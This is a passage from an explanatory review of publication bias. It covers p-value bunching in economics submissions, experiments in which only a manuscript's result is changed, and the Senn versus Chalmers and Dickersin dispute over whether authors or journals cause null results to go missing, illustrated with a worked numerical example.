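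Callaham and colleagues also concluded that positive results were over-represented among the submitted abstracts. They based this on funnel plots, which chart each study's effect against its size to show whether small studies with null results are missing. A whole specialty's research for one year is too varied for this method to be reliable, so their evidence about the people who selected abstracts is stronger than their evidence about what researchers chose to submit.

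### Bunching in economics

The medical studies classify whole papers as positive or null, while economists have looked at the individual estimates inside papers, of which there may be dozens. Dividing an estimate by its standard error gives a z-statistic, and the further this is from zero, the smaller the p-value. A z-statistic of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, and one of 1.645 to a p-value of 0.10, a weaker threshold that economists also use.

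If researchers reported whatever they found, the number of results would decline smoothly as p-values rose. There would be at least as many results between 0.040 and 0.045 as between 0.045 and 0.050, and no sudden change at 0.05, since nothing about the economy depends on that number. When authors or journals discard null results, the count drops abruptly above 0.05 but the pattern below it stays the same. When authors adjust an analysis until the p-value falls below 0.05 and then stop, they also produce bunching, a surplus of results just on the significant side of the threshold.

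Bunching in published papers therefore shows that somebody has interfered with the results, but not who. Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, obtained the manuscripts that would help to tell. They studied submissions from 2013 to 2018 to the *Journal of Human Resources*, a leading journal in applied microeconomics, which accepted about 6% of what it received. (In their title, "publication bias" means only the part played by reviewers and editors.)

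The journal desk-rejected 2,365 papers in those years, rejected 1,018 after review and accepted 223. Brodeur and colleagues took a random sample of 250 papers from each group of rejections, along with all the accepted papers. They then removed papers without a clear experiment or a close substitute, such as a comparison of regions before and after only some of them changed a policy. This left 171 desk rejections, 210 rejections after review and 162 accepted papers. They included both the first submission and the published version of each accepted paper, which brought the total to 705 manuscripts, with 20,206 test statistics from the main results tables.

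### What authors sent to the *Journal of Human Resources*

Estimates in first submissions were already bunched near the 5% and 10% significance thresholds, so peer review at this journal cannot have produced the bunching. About 42% of these estimates were significant at the 5% level and 51% at the 10% level. The overall pattern closely resembled the one that earlier work had found in 25 leading economics journals, if anything with more bunching at the 10% level.

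It is less certain how much of the hump comes from p-hacking, because authors round their figures. An estimate printed as 0.020 with a standard error of 0.010 gives a z-statistic of exactly 2 and a p-value of 0.0455, which falls in the band just below 0.05 where p-hacked results would also collect. The p-value from the unrounded figures could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.06. Brodeur and colleagues found 232 statistics equal to exactly 2.

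To correct for this, they replaced rounded figures with random values from the range each could represent. Nearly all their formal tests for p-hacking then stopped detecting it. This does not rule out p-hacking by authors, because adding random noise would also blur any genuine bunching. The distribution also kept its general shape, with slightly more bunching at the 10% level and slightly less at the 5% level. But the case for widespread p-hacking in these submissions is weaker than it looks from the histograms.

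Some authors had probably revised these manuscripts after a rejection elsewhere, because economists tend to submit to higher-ranked journals first. If an earlier reviewer had pushed them towards significant results, the change would look like the authors' own work by the time the paper reached the *Journal of Human Resources*.

### Editors, reviewers and the net effect

Brodeur and colleagues compared groups of papers by taking the estimates within 0.30 of a threshold on the z scale and calculating what share fell on the significant side. The table gives the difference between groups in percentage points, adjusted for the editor, research method and author characteristics. Standard errors are in brackets, and a difference needs to be about twice its standard error to be significant at the 5% level.

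| Comparison | Near the 10% threshold | Near the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Desk-rejected papers, against those sent for review | +11.9 (4.8) | +2.2 (4.7) |
| Weakly positive reviews, against recommendations to reject | +3.9 (2.8) | +5.3 (3.1) |
| Strongly positive reviews, against recommendations to reject | +4.6 (4.3) | +8.3 (5.0) |
| First drafts of accepted papers, against final versions | +1.0 (3.8) | +2.7 (3.9) |
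| Accepted papers, against all rejected papers | −1.3 (4.0) | 0.0 (3.9) |
| Rejected papers never published, against those published elsewhere | −7.2 (4.3) | +10.0 (4.5) |

Papers that editors rejected immediately had more bunching at the significance threshold than papers they sent to reviewers, the opposite of what one would expect if editors favoured significant results. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that editors filter out false positives, but acknowledge that editors may just have been rejecting weak papers, whose authors were also more likely to have p-hacked. When the researchers looked only at estimates even closer to the threshold, the gap in bunching fell to about 8 points and was no longer significant.

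The difference appears only at the 10% threshold, where the estimates compared have p-values between about 0.05 and 0.18. All of them are null by the usual 5% standard. Desk-rejected papers contained relatively more results just under 0.10 than just over it, but we can infer little from this about how an editor would treat a clear null result compared with a clear positive one.

Reviewers showed the opposite tendency. Estimates were 5 percentage points more likely to be just significant at the 5% level in papers with weakly positive reviews, and 8 points more likely in papers with strongly positive ones. Both differences are significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence that reviewers favour marginally significant results is weak, but it is still the clearest sign in this study of a preference inside the journal.

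Comparing first and final drafts can also help show whether reviewers and editors make authors drop inconvenient results. Accepted papers averaged 31 main estimates at submission and 28 at publication, but the share just past each threshold hardly changed. However, Brodeur and colleagues collected only the main tables, and revisions requested by reviewers often go into appendices and additional checks.

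Accepted and rejected papers had much the same distribution of results, probably because the editors' filter and the reviewers' leaning are both small compared with everything else that decides whether a paper gets in. The two are less likely to be cancelling each other out, since the filter operates at the 10% threshold and the leaning is clearest at the 5% threshold. The estimate at the 5% threshold is zero, give or take nearly 8 points, so it does not exclude a modest preference.

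### What happened to the rejected papers

Brodeur and colleagues then searched for the rejected papers and found that about 59% had appeared in other journals. If authors with null results gave up on publishing sooner than others, the rest should have had fewer significant results than those 59%.

They had fewer results just past the 10% threshold but more just past the 5% threshold, by about 10 points. Brodeur and colleagues take this as evidence against a "graveyard" of null papers that nobody would publish. The 10-point estimate is imprecise, and with a narrower range it shrinks to 6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Authors had thought all of these papers good enough to send to a leading journal, so a graveyard could still exist among papers that were never submitted anywhere.

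Brodeur and colleagues invited 561 economists who had published in leading journals to take a survey, and 143 completed it. About 30% had stopped a study in the previous five years after finding null results, and 27% had refrained from submitting a paper for that reason. Nearly half had reported only some of the outcomes they examined. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the importance of statistical significance to editors and reviewers at 8 on average. Those who rated it higher were more likely to have abandoned a null result, by about 8 percentage points for each point on the scale.

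In their conclusion, Brodeur and colleagues call the economists' belief in a strong preference false. The belief may well be exaggerated, but their evidence does not establish that it is wrong. They say that papers with and without marginally significant results may differ in ways they could not observe, and their figures for reviewers point weakly in the direction the economists expected.

### The reproduction

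De Gendre and Salamanca (2025), in *Reproduction Report on "Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias"*, rechecked the study for the Institute for Replication, which arranges checks of published research. They could mostly reproduce the original figures from the data. The main results also held when they removed small amounts of data at random or changed how close to a threshold an estimate had to be to be included.

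The results were more sensitive to leaving out papers that contributed many estimates, to some choices in the tests for a jump at the threshold, and to replacing some tests with others that should have been equivalent. De Gendre and Salamanca then ran their own tests of the main hypotheses, which supported the claims that desk-rejected papers show more bunching than papers sent for review and that first submissions and final drafts are similar. They do not list the reviewers' leaning towards significance among the claims their tests support, and they conclude that peer review after the desk stage does not seem to affect p-hacking or publication bias.

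Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Response to de Gendre and Salamanca's Comment*, welcomed the report and clarified a minor point about sample sizes. They also noted that the editorial data are highly confidential and access is substantially restricted, so few other researchers will be able to test these findings further.

### The manuscripts nobody sent

All of these studies begin with papers that authors chose to submit. Lee and colleagues and van Lent and colleagues both found more positive submissions than null ones and took this as a sign that authors hold null results back. They may be right, but the share of positive submissions is weak evidence for it. That share was 53% at *JAMA*, 61% in the drug trials and 87% in Lee and colleagues' sample, and any of these could match the share of positive results among all finished studies of that kind. Unlike the TESS audits, journals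 have no list of finished studies to check it against.

The null papers that journals receive may be unusually good, as the first TESS audit suggested, or unusually weak, since Brodeur and colleagues found some imprecise evidence that the most successful economists are the most likely to withhold null results. *Misunderstanding publication bias* (Senn, Berger and Roger, 2012) argues that, because of such differences in quality, equal acceptance rates do not show that editors are impartial.

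Adjusting for quality helps only as far as investigators can measure it. Olson and colleagues used a set of indicators, and Lee and colleagues scored 123 of their 1,107 manuscripts. Brodeur and colleagues point out that isolating the effect of significance would require two groups of reviewed papers that differed only in significance. No journal's files contain such groups, so investigators have to create them by writing the manuscripts themselves.

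## Experiments that change only the result in a manuscript

Suppose the dental clinic wrote two versions of its paper on text-message reminders, identical except that 50 patients in the reminder group missed their appointments in one version and 60 in the other. If a journal assigned the versions to reviewers at random, any difference in their ratings beyond chance would have to come from the result. The clinic's choices about what to write up and submit could not distort the comparison, and neither could differences in quality, because both versions describe the same trial.

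Researchers have run these experiments since the 1970s, usually with invented studies. The experiments measure reviewers' preferences, which only partly determine a journal's decision.

### Mahoney's five versions

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, described what he believed was the first controlled experiment on journal review. He wrote a short paper about an imaginary study of whether preschool children would lose interest in puzzles once they stopped winning toys for solving them. Behaviourists, who used rewards to change behaviour, strongly denied that rewards had this effect. Mahoney sent the paper to 75 people who had reviewed for a behaviourist journal, and 67 returned reviews.

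Some reviewers saw results that supported the behaviourist view, while others saw the same data with the labels of two groups swapped, so that rewards appeared to do harm. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the identical methods at 4.2 in the first version and 2.4 in the second. Their overall recommendations averaged 3.2 and 1.8, respectively.

Mahoney had also made a mistake. The methods section had eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 25% of the reviewers who read the supportive results pointed this out, compared with 71% of those who read the unwelcome ones.

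Mahoney was testing for confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with one's own views. The unwelcome version reported a clear effect in the direction that behaviourists disliked, not a null result, although the experiment is often cited as evidence of bias against null results. Two other versions had ambiguous results, which are closer to null, and reviewers rated those even lower (0.5 and 1.4). The fifth version had no results at all and scored 3.4, slightly more than the supportive one.

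Only 12 to 14 reviewers read each version, and they agreed little with one another. Boudreau's review of randomised experiments on peer review, *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, therefore treats Mahoney's study as an important forerunner and not as a precise estimate. With groups this small, a few harsh reviewers in one group could produce much of the difference. The two groups with ambiguous results gave the methods almost the same rating, yet 54% of one group and 29% of the other mentioned the impossible number of children.

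### A fabricated trial at two orthopaedic journals

Gwendolyn Emerson, the surgeon Seth Leopold and their colleagues ran a much larger experiment in 2008 and 2009 and published it in 2010. They invented a randomised trial of antibiotics for patients having joint replacements or spine surgery. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, which reported an early presentation of the findings, all the fictional patients received a dose before surgery, and half also received antibiotics for another 24 hours. One regimen did better in the positive version of the manuscript, while neither clearly did better in the other version.

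Surgeons were divided over which regimen to use, so Leopold thought either result would matter to patient care. This removes one legitimate reason for preferring the positive version, that it would be more useful to doctors. The researchers also planted the same five errors in both versions.

They sent one of the two versions, chosen at random, to each of 238 reviewers for either *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* or the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, and 210 returned reviews. The reviewers knew that a test manuscript might arrive during the year, and could opt out, but nobody told them that this manuscript was the test. Knowing that a test might come may have made them more careful than usual.

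| | Positive version | No-difference version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% | < 0.001 |
| Planted errors reported, on average | 0.41 | 0.85 | < 0.001 |
| Average score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 | 0.005 |

Reviewers recommended the positive version more often than the no-difference version, by 17 percentage points (approximate 95% confidence interval 9 to 26). In the early figures that Science News reported, the gap was much wider at the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, where 98% of reviewers recommended the positive version and 71% the no-difference version. At *Clinical Orthopaedics* the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

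Reviewers missed most of the errors in both versions, but they reported about twice as many when the trial found no difference. Perhaps the null result made them suspicious and they read more closely, or perhaps they decided against the paper first and then listed faults to justify the decision. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it counted only the errors that reviewers reported, and reviewers may notice more than they write down. Boudreau makes the same point about an earlier experiment with planted errors in emergency medicine.

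A preference for positive results can make reviewers and editors more critical of a null paper's methods. A reviewer who finds an error in a null paper has a legitimate reason to mark it down, and may never realise that they would have missed the same error in a positive paper. Dickersin and colleagues heard editors at *JAMA*'s editorial meetings talk far more about design than about whether results were positive. This is less reassuring than it may seem, because editors could discuss only methods and still treat null papers more harshly.

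### The null result penalty among economists

Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022), in *The Null Result Penalty*, surveyed economists instead of testing reviewers at work. They invited 14,087 researchers at 200 leading institutions, and 480 completed the survey. Each read short descriptions of four imaginary studies loosely based on real ones.

One described an experiment in Texas with 1,188 high-school graduates, half of whom received $8,000 towards college. Respondents learned that the money had raised the share completing a degree by either 6.6 percentage points or 1.1. The standard error was 2.9 in both cases, so the two estimates were equally precise, but only the first was statistically significant. Chopra and colleagues also varied the seniority and university of the imaginary researchers, partly to disguise the purpose of the survey.

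They then asked respondents how likely a named journal was to publish the study if the researchers submitted it there. A null result lowered the estimated chance of publication by 14.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.2), or about a quarter. It also lowered ratings of the study's quality by 0.37 standard deviations and of its importance by 0.33. Respondents expected a null result to lower their colleagues' ratings somewhat more, by 0.46 and 0.42 standard deviations.

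The penalty was similar among PhD students, highly cited economists and people who had edited a journal. Only about 67 respondents had been editors, so the estimate for them is less certain, but nothing suggests that experience with publishing removes the preference.

Respondents put the average chance of publication unrealistically high, at about 56% for studies with significant results and 42% for null ones. One of the named journals, the *Journal of Human Resources*, accepts about 6% of submissions. The survey is therefore weaker evidence of how much harder null results are to publish than of economists' belief that they are harder.

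### Whether the penalty is a mistake

It can be rational to rate a study lower because it found no effect. Suppose an economist thinks there is an 80% chance that the college money works, and that half of all studies are good. Good studies reach the right answer 90% of the time and poor ones 60% of the time. When a study finds no effect, the chance that it is a good one falls from 50% to 37%, because the result is probably wrong and poor studies are wrong more often. If the economist had started with no opinion about whether the money works, that chance would have stayed at 50%. Chopra and colleagues formalized this argument and then looked for signs that respondents were reasoning this way.

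Some respondents saw what a group of experts had predicted. If respondents were inferring quality from how surprising a result was, the penalty for a null result should have been smaller when the experts had predicted almost no effect. Instead, the penalty on publishability was 1.9 points larger than with no forecast, a difference that could easily be chance. When the experts had predicted a large effect, the penalty was 6.3 points larger than with no forecast (interval 1.1 to 11.4).

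Chopra and colleagues conclude that economists do not expect journals to reward surprising null results, which fits the figures. They also take the forecasts as evidence against the quality explanation, but this is less convincing because that explanation predicts the larger penalty found after a high forecast. The quality ratings did not follow this pattern, but they were too imprecise to rule it out.

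The way the statistics were presented provides better evidence of a mistake. Some respondents saw a p-value and others saw a standard error, although either can be calculated from the other and the estimate. With p-values, a null result lowered the publishability rating by 3.7 points more, a difference significant only at the 10% level, and lowered the quality rating by 0.34 standard deviations more. If the two groups were about the same size, null results lowered the quality rating by roughly 0.2 standard deviations when respondents saw standard errors and 0.55 when they saw p-values. It's hard to think of a good reason why reporting a p-value should make the same study worse.

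In a second survey, Chopra and colleagues asked 95 graduate students and early-career economists how precisely the main result had been estimated. They rated null results as 1.27 standard deviations less precise than significant ones, even though the standard errors were the same. They also gave null studies a 19.8-point lower chance of publication, which replicates the main finding in a smaller and less experienced sample. Some respondents may have judged precision relative to the size of the effect. In that sense, an estimate of 6.6 with a standard error of 2.9 is more precise than an estimate of 1.1 with the same standard error.

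Two studies with the same standard error can also differ in how conclusive they are. In the null version of the Texas study, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4.6 to 6.8 percentage points, which includes the 6.6-point effect from the positive version. Readers of the positive version learn that the money probably works, but the null version leaves open that it may do nothing or may work just as well as in the positive version. The same is true of two of the other four studies in the survey. Part of the penalty could therefore be a sensible response to an inconclusive result.

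### A smaller effect at a psychology conference

In *Metascience on Peer Review*, Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz tested reviewers who were judging real submissions to a psychology conference that the three had organised in 2015. They added an invented abstract to the real ones, and randomly varied whether its main result was significant and whether it described an original study or a replication.

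Neuroskeptic reports in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* that the 127 reviewers rated the version with a significant result about 1 point higher on a 10-point scale (p = 0.039). They showed no preference between original studies and replications. Elson and colleagues concluded that the bias was small and unlikely to have noticeably affected which abstracts the conference accepted.

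The p-value implies that the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 2 points, so this is weak evidence that the effect is small as well as weak evidence that it exists. There are also reasons why it might not apply elsewhere. The abstracts were limited to 300 words, which left reviewers with little besides the result to judge. On the other hand, the division of psychologists behind the conference was unusually sympathetic to open science, and its members may have known to be fair to null results. (Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous blogger who often criticises scientific publishing, was the keynote speaker.)

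### From one reviewer to a journal's decision

*Biased under-reporting of research reflects biased under-submission more than biased editorial rejection* (Chalmers, Dickersin and colleagues, 2013) cites four experiments as showing that papers without significant differences were less likely to be accepted. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Mahoney's experiment did not include a clear null result. Peters and Ceci resubmitted articles that journals had already published, which does not test whether a paper's results affect its acceptance. Emerson and colleagues' trial is the best of the four, but it measured reviewers' recommendations, not journals' decisions.

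Journals usually consult more than one reviewer, and a journal that requires all of them to be in favour could magnify their bias. Suppose two reviewers judge the antibiotic trial independently, with the preferences that Emerson and colleagues found. If the editor accepts it only when both are in favour, the positive version would get in 95% of the time and the null version 64% of the time, a ratio of 1.48 instead of the 1.22 for a single reviewer. If one favourable review were enough, the figures would be 99.9% and 96%, and the preference would hardly matter.

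Editors can also overrule reviewers, but it is unclear whether that would reduce the bias. The editors in Chopra and colleagues' survey penalised null results about as much as the other respondents did. Nothing depended on their answers, though, and an editor with a full manuscript and a colleague's objections might decide differently. The orthopaedic reviewers, by contrast, believed that their recommendations could affect a real paper, but they all judged the same one, and surgeons might react differently to a null result on another question.

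Taken at face value, a ratio of 1.22 means that a journal accepting 15% of null papers would accept about 18% of equally good positive ones. The records of real submissions don't rule out a preference of that size. But this calculation probably understates the effect that the orthopaedic reviewers' preference would have at a selective journal. Almost all of them recommended the positive version, which limited how large its measured advantage could be.

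The quality ratings in Chopra and colleagues' survey avoid that problem. If a journal accepts the top 15% of null papers by perceived quality, and reviewers rate positive papers 0.37 standard deviations higher, about 25% of positive papers will meet the same standard. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* could not rule out a preference that large at *JAMA*, but the combined evidence from medical journals puts the upper limit for positive papers at about 19%. Economics may differ from medicine, and judgements of short descriptions may exaggerate the penalty for null results. The null papers that authors submit may also be better than the positive ones, which an experiment that uses the same manuscript for both could not detect.

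## Why equal acceptance rates do not clear the journals

If authors submit only their best null results, a journal can hold those papers to a higher standard than positive ones and still accept both at the same rate. Equal acceptance rates in journal records would then be compatible with the preference for positive results that reviewers showed in experiments. Stephen Senn made this argument in 2012, and two longtime publication bias researchers disputed it.

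### The exchange over *Bad Pharma*

Ben Goldacre, a British doctor and writer, started the argument with *Bad Pharma* (2012), his book on how drug companies mislead doctors. He asked whether editors might be responsible for the missing null trials, described the study of 745 manuscripts at *JAMA* and similar work at other journals, and concluded that "the journals seem blameless".

In *Misunderstanding publication bias*, Senn answered that studies of this kind could not show that journals are impartial, whatever acceptance rates they found. Clinical trials make their groups comparable by assigning patients to treatments at random, whereas authors choose which manuscripts to submit. Goldacre himself said that authors submit fewer null studies, and Senn thought it almost impossible that the ones they do submit would match the positive ones in quality.

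Iain Chalmers and Kay Dickersin replied to Senn in January 2013. They agreed that editors' decisions may contribute to the bias, and that the journal studies do not justify confidence that editors have no preference. But they complained that Senn had ignored the evidence that researchers' decisions about what to submit are the main cause.

Less than three weeks later, Senn (2013), in *Authors are also reviewers*, objected that they were citing the research he had called into question. He also pointed out the irony that researchers who warned that missing trials distort the evidence on treatments had judged editors only on submitted manuscripts, as if the unsubmitted ones didn't matter.

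### Submitting by quality or by chance of acceptance

In his reply, Senn contrasts two extreme rules that authors might follow. Under the Q hypothesis, authors submit papers according to quality. The positive and null papers that reach a journal are then comparable, and equal acceptance rates are good evidence that the journal treats them alike. Under the P hypothesis, authors submit according to the probability of acceptance. If editors prefer positive results, a null study must be better than a positive one to have the same chance of acceptance. The editors' preference then appears as a difference in quality between the null and positive papers submitted, and acceptance rates may not differ.

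Senn thought the P hypothesis more reasonable because it is what self-interest recommends. Let Y be 1 for a positive study and 0 for a null one, and let q be its quality. P(q,Y) is its chance of acceptance, R(Y) is the author's reward for publishing it and C(Y) is the cost of submitting it. The author expects to gain P(q,Y) × R(Y) and to spend C(Y), so submission is worthwhile when

P(q,Y) > C(Y) / R(Y)

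If preparing and submitting a paper takes three weeks' work, and the author would give ten weeks' work to have it published, submitting is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance exceeds 30%. This threshold is the same for both kinds of result when the work required and the value of publication are the same.

Senn illustrated this with two imaginary curves relating a paper's quality, from 0 to 100, to its chance of acceptance, with positive studies more likely to be accepted at every level of quality. If authors submit everything above a certain quality, a positive study that only just qualifies has a 27% chance of acceptance in his example, while a null study of the same quality has a 5% chance. If they submit whatever has at least a 20% chance of acceptance, a positive study needs a quality of 46 and a null study needs 66.

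Publishing a null result may also bring a smaller reward, for instance by doing less for a career. If publication is worth only six weeks' work, the author needs a chance of acceptance above 50% to justify submitting. Some null results would then go unsubmitted even if editors were impartial and authors knew it, and the cause would lie with whoever hands out the rewards. The null papers that authors did submit would have an unusually good chance of acceptance, so an impartial journal should accept a higher share of them than of the positive ones, and equal acceptance rates would suggest possible bias against null results.

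The work required to publish also matters. Writing a paper takes far longer than sending a finished manuscript to another journal, so an author who doubts that anyone will take a null result has the most reason to stop before writing. In the first TESS audit, most of the loss occurred at that point.

Senn used a trial of more than 18,000 patients with osteoarthritis to explain how an expected decision can distort the evidence about that decision. Patients taking low-dose aspirin had more heart attacks and similar events than those not taking it, although experiments show that aspirin helps to prevent them. The trial's investigators weren't surprised, because patients at higher risk are more likely to take aspirin. An observer who didn't know this might conclude that aspirin was harmful or, if the two groups had had equal rates, that it had no effect.

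The argument so far has a gap, because Senn's thresholds describe papers that are barely worth submitting, while a journal's acceptance rate is an average over everything it receives. Equal chances of acceptance at the threshold don't guarantee equal averages, and Senn acknowledges that the result depends on the mix of studies. A numerical example makes it easier to see whether a strong preference can hide behind similar acceptance rates.

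### A worked example

In an invented example, researchers finish 1,000 positive and 1,000 null studies. Both groups have the same mix of quality, and journals prefer positive results at every level of quality.

| Quality | Studies of each kind | Chance of acceptance, positive | Chance of acceptance, null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 10% | 2% |
| Middle | 450 | 30% | 10% |
| High | 50 | 50% | 30% |

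Authors know these chances and submit any study with a chance of 30% or more. They submit 500 positive studies, and journals accept 160 (32%), of which 135 are of middle quality and 25 of high quality. They submit only the 50 best null studies, and journals accept 15 (30%). The odds ratio is about 1.10, close to the pooled figure of 1.06 for real submissions.

An investigator with access to the journals' files would see almost no preference. Another investigator, following all 2,000 studies from the start, would find that authors had submitted 50% of the positive ones and 5% of the null ones. Counting write-up and submission as one step, the accounting identity gives

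P₊ / P₀ = (0.50 / 0.05) × (0.32 / 0.30) = 10 × 1.07 = 10.7

Editorial preference produced the entire gap, even though about 97% of it, on a log scale, arises while authors control the studies. The authors applied the same rule to both kinds of result. If journals had treated the two alike, and authors had known it, that rule would have led them to submit 500 null studies as well.

The next table changes the journals' behaviour, the authors' behaviour, or both. In every row, journals accept 160 of 500 submitted positive papers.

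| Journals | Authors | Null papers submitted | Null papers accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer positive results | Submit by chance of acceptance | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Treat both alike | Haven't noticed the change | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Prefer positive results | Submit by quality | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| Treat both alike | Submit by quality, or have noticed the change | 500 | 160 | 32% |

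If journals become neutral but authors don't notice, only 25 null studies are published. The journals then accept null papers at a higher rate than positive ones, so an investigator might conclude that they are biased against positive results. If authors instead start submitting by quality while journals keep their preference for positive results, the number of published null studies rises to 60. The acceptance rate for null papers falls to 12%, making the journals' unchanged preference obvious in their records.

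### Why shares of blame do not add up

In the first row, journals publish 160 positive studies and 15 null ones, a gap of 145 papers. Changing only the journals' behavior recovers 10 of those papers (7%), while changing only the authors' behavior recovers 45 (31%). The other 90 appear only when both change, because a null study has to be submitted and then accepted, so each change adds more papers once the other has been made.

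Working backwards from the last row gives very different figures. If authors submit by quality, introducing the journals' preference removes 100 null papers. If journals are neutral, introducing the authors' caution removes 135. Together they remove 235, far more than the 145 papers actually missing. The separate contributions therefore add up to 162% of the gap, compared with 38% when calculated from the other end.

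The average of the two calculations, which assigns 55 papers to journals and 90 to authors, doesn't predict what any particular reform would achieve. The claim that authors cause most publication bias has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the journals are doing and whether authors would respond if the journals changed.

Authors could take a few years to learn that journals have changed, so the second and fourth rows may describe the same authors before and after they find out. An investigator who looked before then would find that the journals' neutrality had recovered 10 papers and might conclude that the editors had never been the problem.

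Authors might instead have lost interest in null results for reasons unrelated to journals. Suppose that journals are impartial and that authors abandon nine out of ten of the null studies they would otherwise submit, regardless of quality. Authors would then submit 45 studies of middle quality and five of high quality, and journals would accept about 16 of the 50, or 32%, compared with 15 of 50 in the original example. The journals' files would look nearly identical in the two cases. But making the journals neutral would eventually recover every missing paper in the original example and none in this one, where the journals are already neutral.

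The only visible difference is the quality of the submitted null papers. All 50 are of high quality when authors anticipate a preference, compared with five of the 50 when they lose interest at random. This also weakens one of Senn's arguments for the P hypothesis. He argues that because authors submit fewer null studies, the mix of quality is unlikely to be the same, but it would be the same if authors were equally likely to lose interest in good and mediocre studies.

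### The case that authors are the main cause

Chalmers and Dickersin did think that authors lose interest. They quoted their earlier history of the subject, *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research* (Dickersin and Chalmers, 2010), which reports that researchers who don't submit a study usually say they were "not interested" in the results. They rarely give rejection by a journal as the reason.

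*Reporting bias in medical research* cites a follow-up of studies approved by American ethics committees in which journals had rejected only 6 of the 124 unpublished studies. If editors had accepted all six, the other 118 would still have been unpublished.

This shows where studies disappear, but the P hypothesis also predicts few rejections, because authors who can tell that a paper will be rejected have no reason to submit it. In the worked example, journals reject only 35 of the 985 null studies that never reach print, or about 4%, even though the journals' preference causes the whole gap.

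The motives authors report are harder to reconcile with Senn's argument. If authors were mainly anticipating rejection, we would expect them to mention it more often than lack of time or interest, but in medical surveys they don't. Song, Loke and Hooper caution that the reasons are interrelated and that respondents may have picked only some of those that applied. Response rates in the surveys they reviewed ranged from 8% to 100%. In the first TESS audit, however, expected rejection was the most common explanation. Expected rejection and lack of time or interest probably both play a part, in proportions that vary between fields.

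Sponsors are a more serious problem for the P hypothesis. A drug company may lose sales if it publishes a trial in which its product failed. In Senn's terms, the reward for publishing is then negative, so the company would not gain by submitting the trial even if acceptance were certain. Dickersin and Chalmers describe an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had judged 36 of them negative or questionable. Of those 36, companies and investigators left 22 unpublished, presented 11 as positive, and published only three in a form consistent with the FDA's judgement.

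Either a marketing department or an author anticipating a fussy reviewer might have turned those 11 trials into positive papers, so this evidence fits both accounts. Concealment of harm points to the people who hold the results, because a journal would be unlikely to reject evidence that a widely used drug is dangerous as uninteresting. In 2004 the New York attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of suppressing evidence about the risks of its antidepressant paroxetine. For commercially sensitive trials, then, Chalmers and Dickersin have good grounds for looking first at those who hold the results.

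Chalmers and Dickersin also agree with Goldacre that researchers and sponsors are more culpable than editors. They argue that patients take part in trials on the understanding that the results will add to knowledge, and that researchers and sponsors betray that trust when they withhold the results. The P hypothesis does not refute this moral argument, but the argument does not show that authors would still withhold null results if journals welcomed them.

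Part of the dispute is about what "publication bias" means. Chalmers and Dickersin observe that Senn seems to use the term only for the editors' contribution, whereas they are discussing every reason why results go unreported. Both sides accept that editors may have a preference. They disagree about whether the authors' contribution can be separated from that preference and called larger, which can't be done in the worked example.

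### Authors and reviewers are mostly the same people

Senn considered his most important argument to be that most researchers both write and review papers, so reviewers are "just authors on another occasion". He thought it improbable that the same person would decide their own null study was not worth submitting and then judge a colleague's null study with perfect fairness. Senn wrote that the Q hypothesis requires researchers to have the personalities of Jekyll and Hyde. He thought the simplest explanation was that they are biased against null results in both roles.

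This is plausible if researchers abandon null results because they think badly of them. In Chopra and colleagues' survey of economists, editors marked null results down about as much as everyone else did, which is consistent with a shared prejudice.

Many people would happily recommend a paper reporting a null result that they would never have got round to writing themselves. This need not be hypocritical, because writing up a null result may take months that the author would rather spend on something else, while reviewing one takes a few hours.

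Researchers may also misjudge one another. Several of those who dropped null results from TESS found them interesting but believed that journals would not, and the economists in Chopra and colleagues' study expected their colleagues to mark null results down somewhat more than they did themselves. If reviewers are a little less prejudiced against null results than authors suppose, authors will hold back papers that they would have accepted as reviewers. The second row of the table shows the extreme case. Authors' pessimism may therefore be partly mistaken even though, as Senn observes, authors and reviewers overlap.

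### Whether submitted null papers are better

Senn cites one study in support of the P hypothesis's prediction about quality. Lynch, Cunningham and colleagues (2007) examined manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and found no significant difference in publication between positive and null studies (p = 0.410), but the null studies were of higher quality (p = 0.003). If editors reward quality, the null studies should have been published more often. They were not, which suggests that something cancelled their advantage.

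Senn's curves assume that better papers have a better chance of acceptance. However, Van Lent and colleagues note that his only supporting study, by Lynch and colleagues, found no relation between quality scores and publication. The scores may have missed what editors cared about, which would make them a poor guide to whether the null papers deserved to do better. Or the editors may not have cared much about quality, in which case higher quality gave the null papers no advantage for bias to offset. Lee and colleagues did find that papers with higher quality scores were accepted more often, which supports Senn's assumption, but they studied different journals.

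A second study of the same journal, *Publication Bias in Orthopaedic Research* (Okike, Kocher and colleagues, 2008), covered 855 manuscripts submitted in 2004 and 2005. Three people graded each study's findings without knowing whether the journal had accepted it. The journal accepted 23.0% of the papers with neutral or negative findings and 21.3% of those with positive findings. The odds of acceptance were 1.10 times as high for neutral or negative papers as for positive ones, and 0.92 times as high after adjustment for the studies' scientific characteristics.

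Under the P hypothesis, adjusting for quality should make the treatment of null papers look worse, because it removes the advantage that kept their acceptance rate up. If the two ratios compare the same things, they moved in that direction, but only slightly. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted ratio is 0.62 to 1.35, so the study found no clear preference but could not rule out that comparable positive papers had about 1.6 times the odds of acceptance. Okike and colleagues told orthopaedic researchers to submit null studies, "confident" that the direction of their findings would not matter, but the interval does not support that much reassurance.

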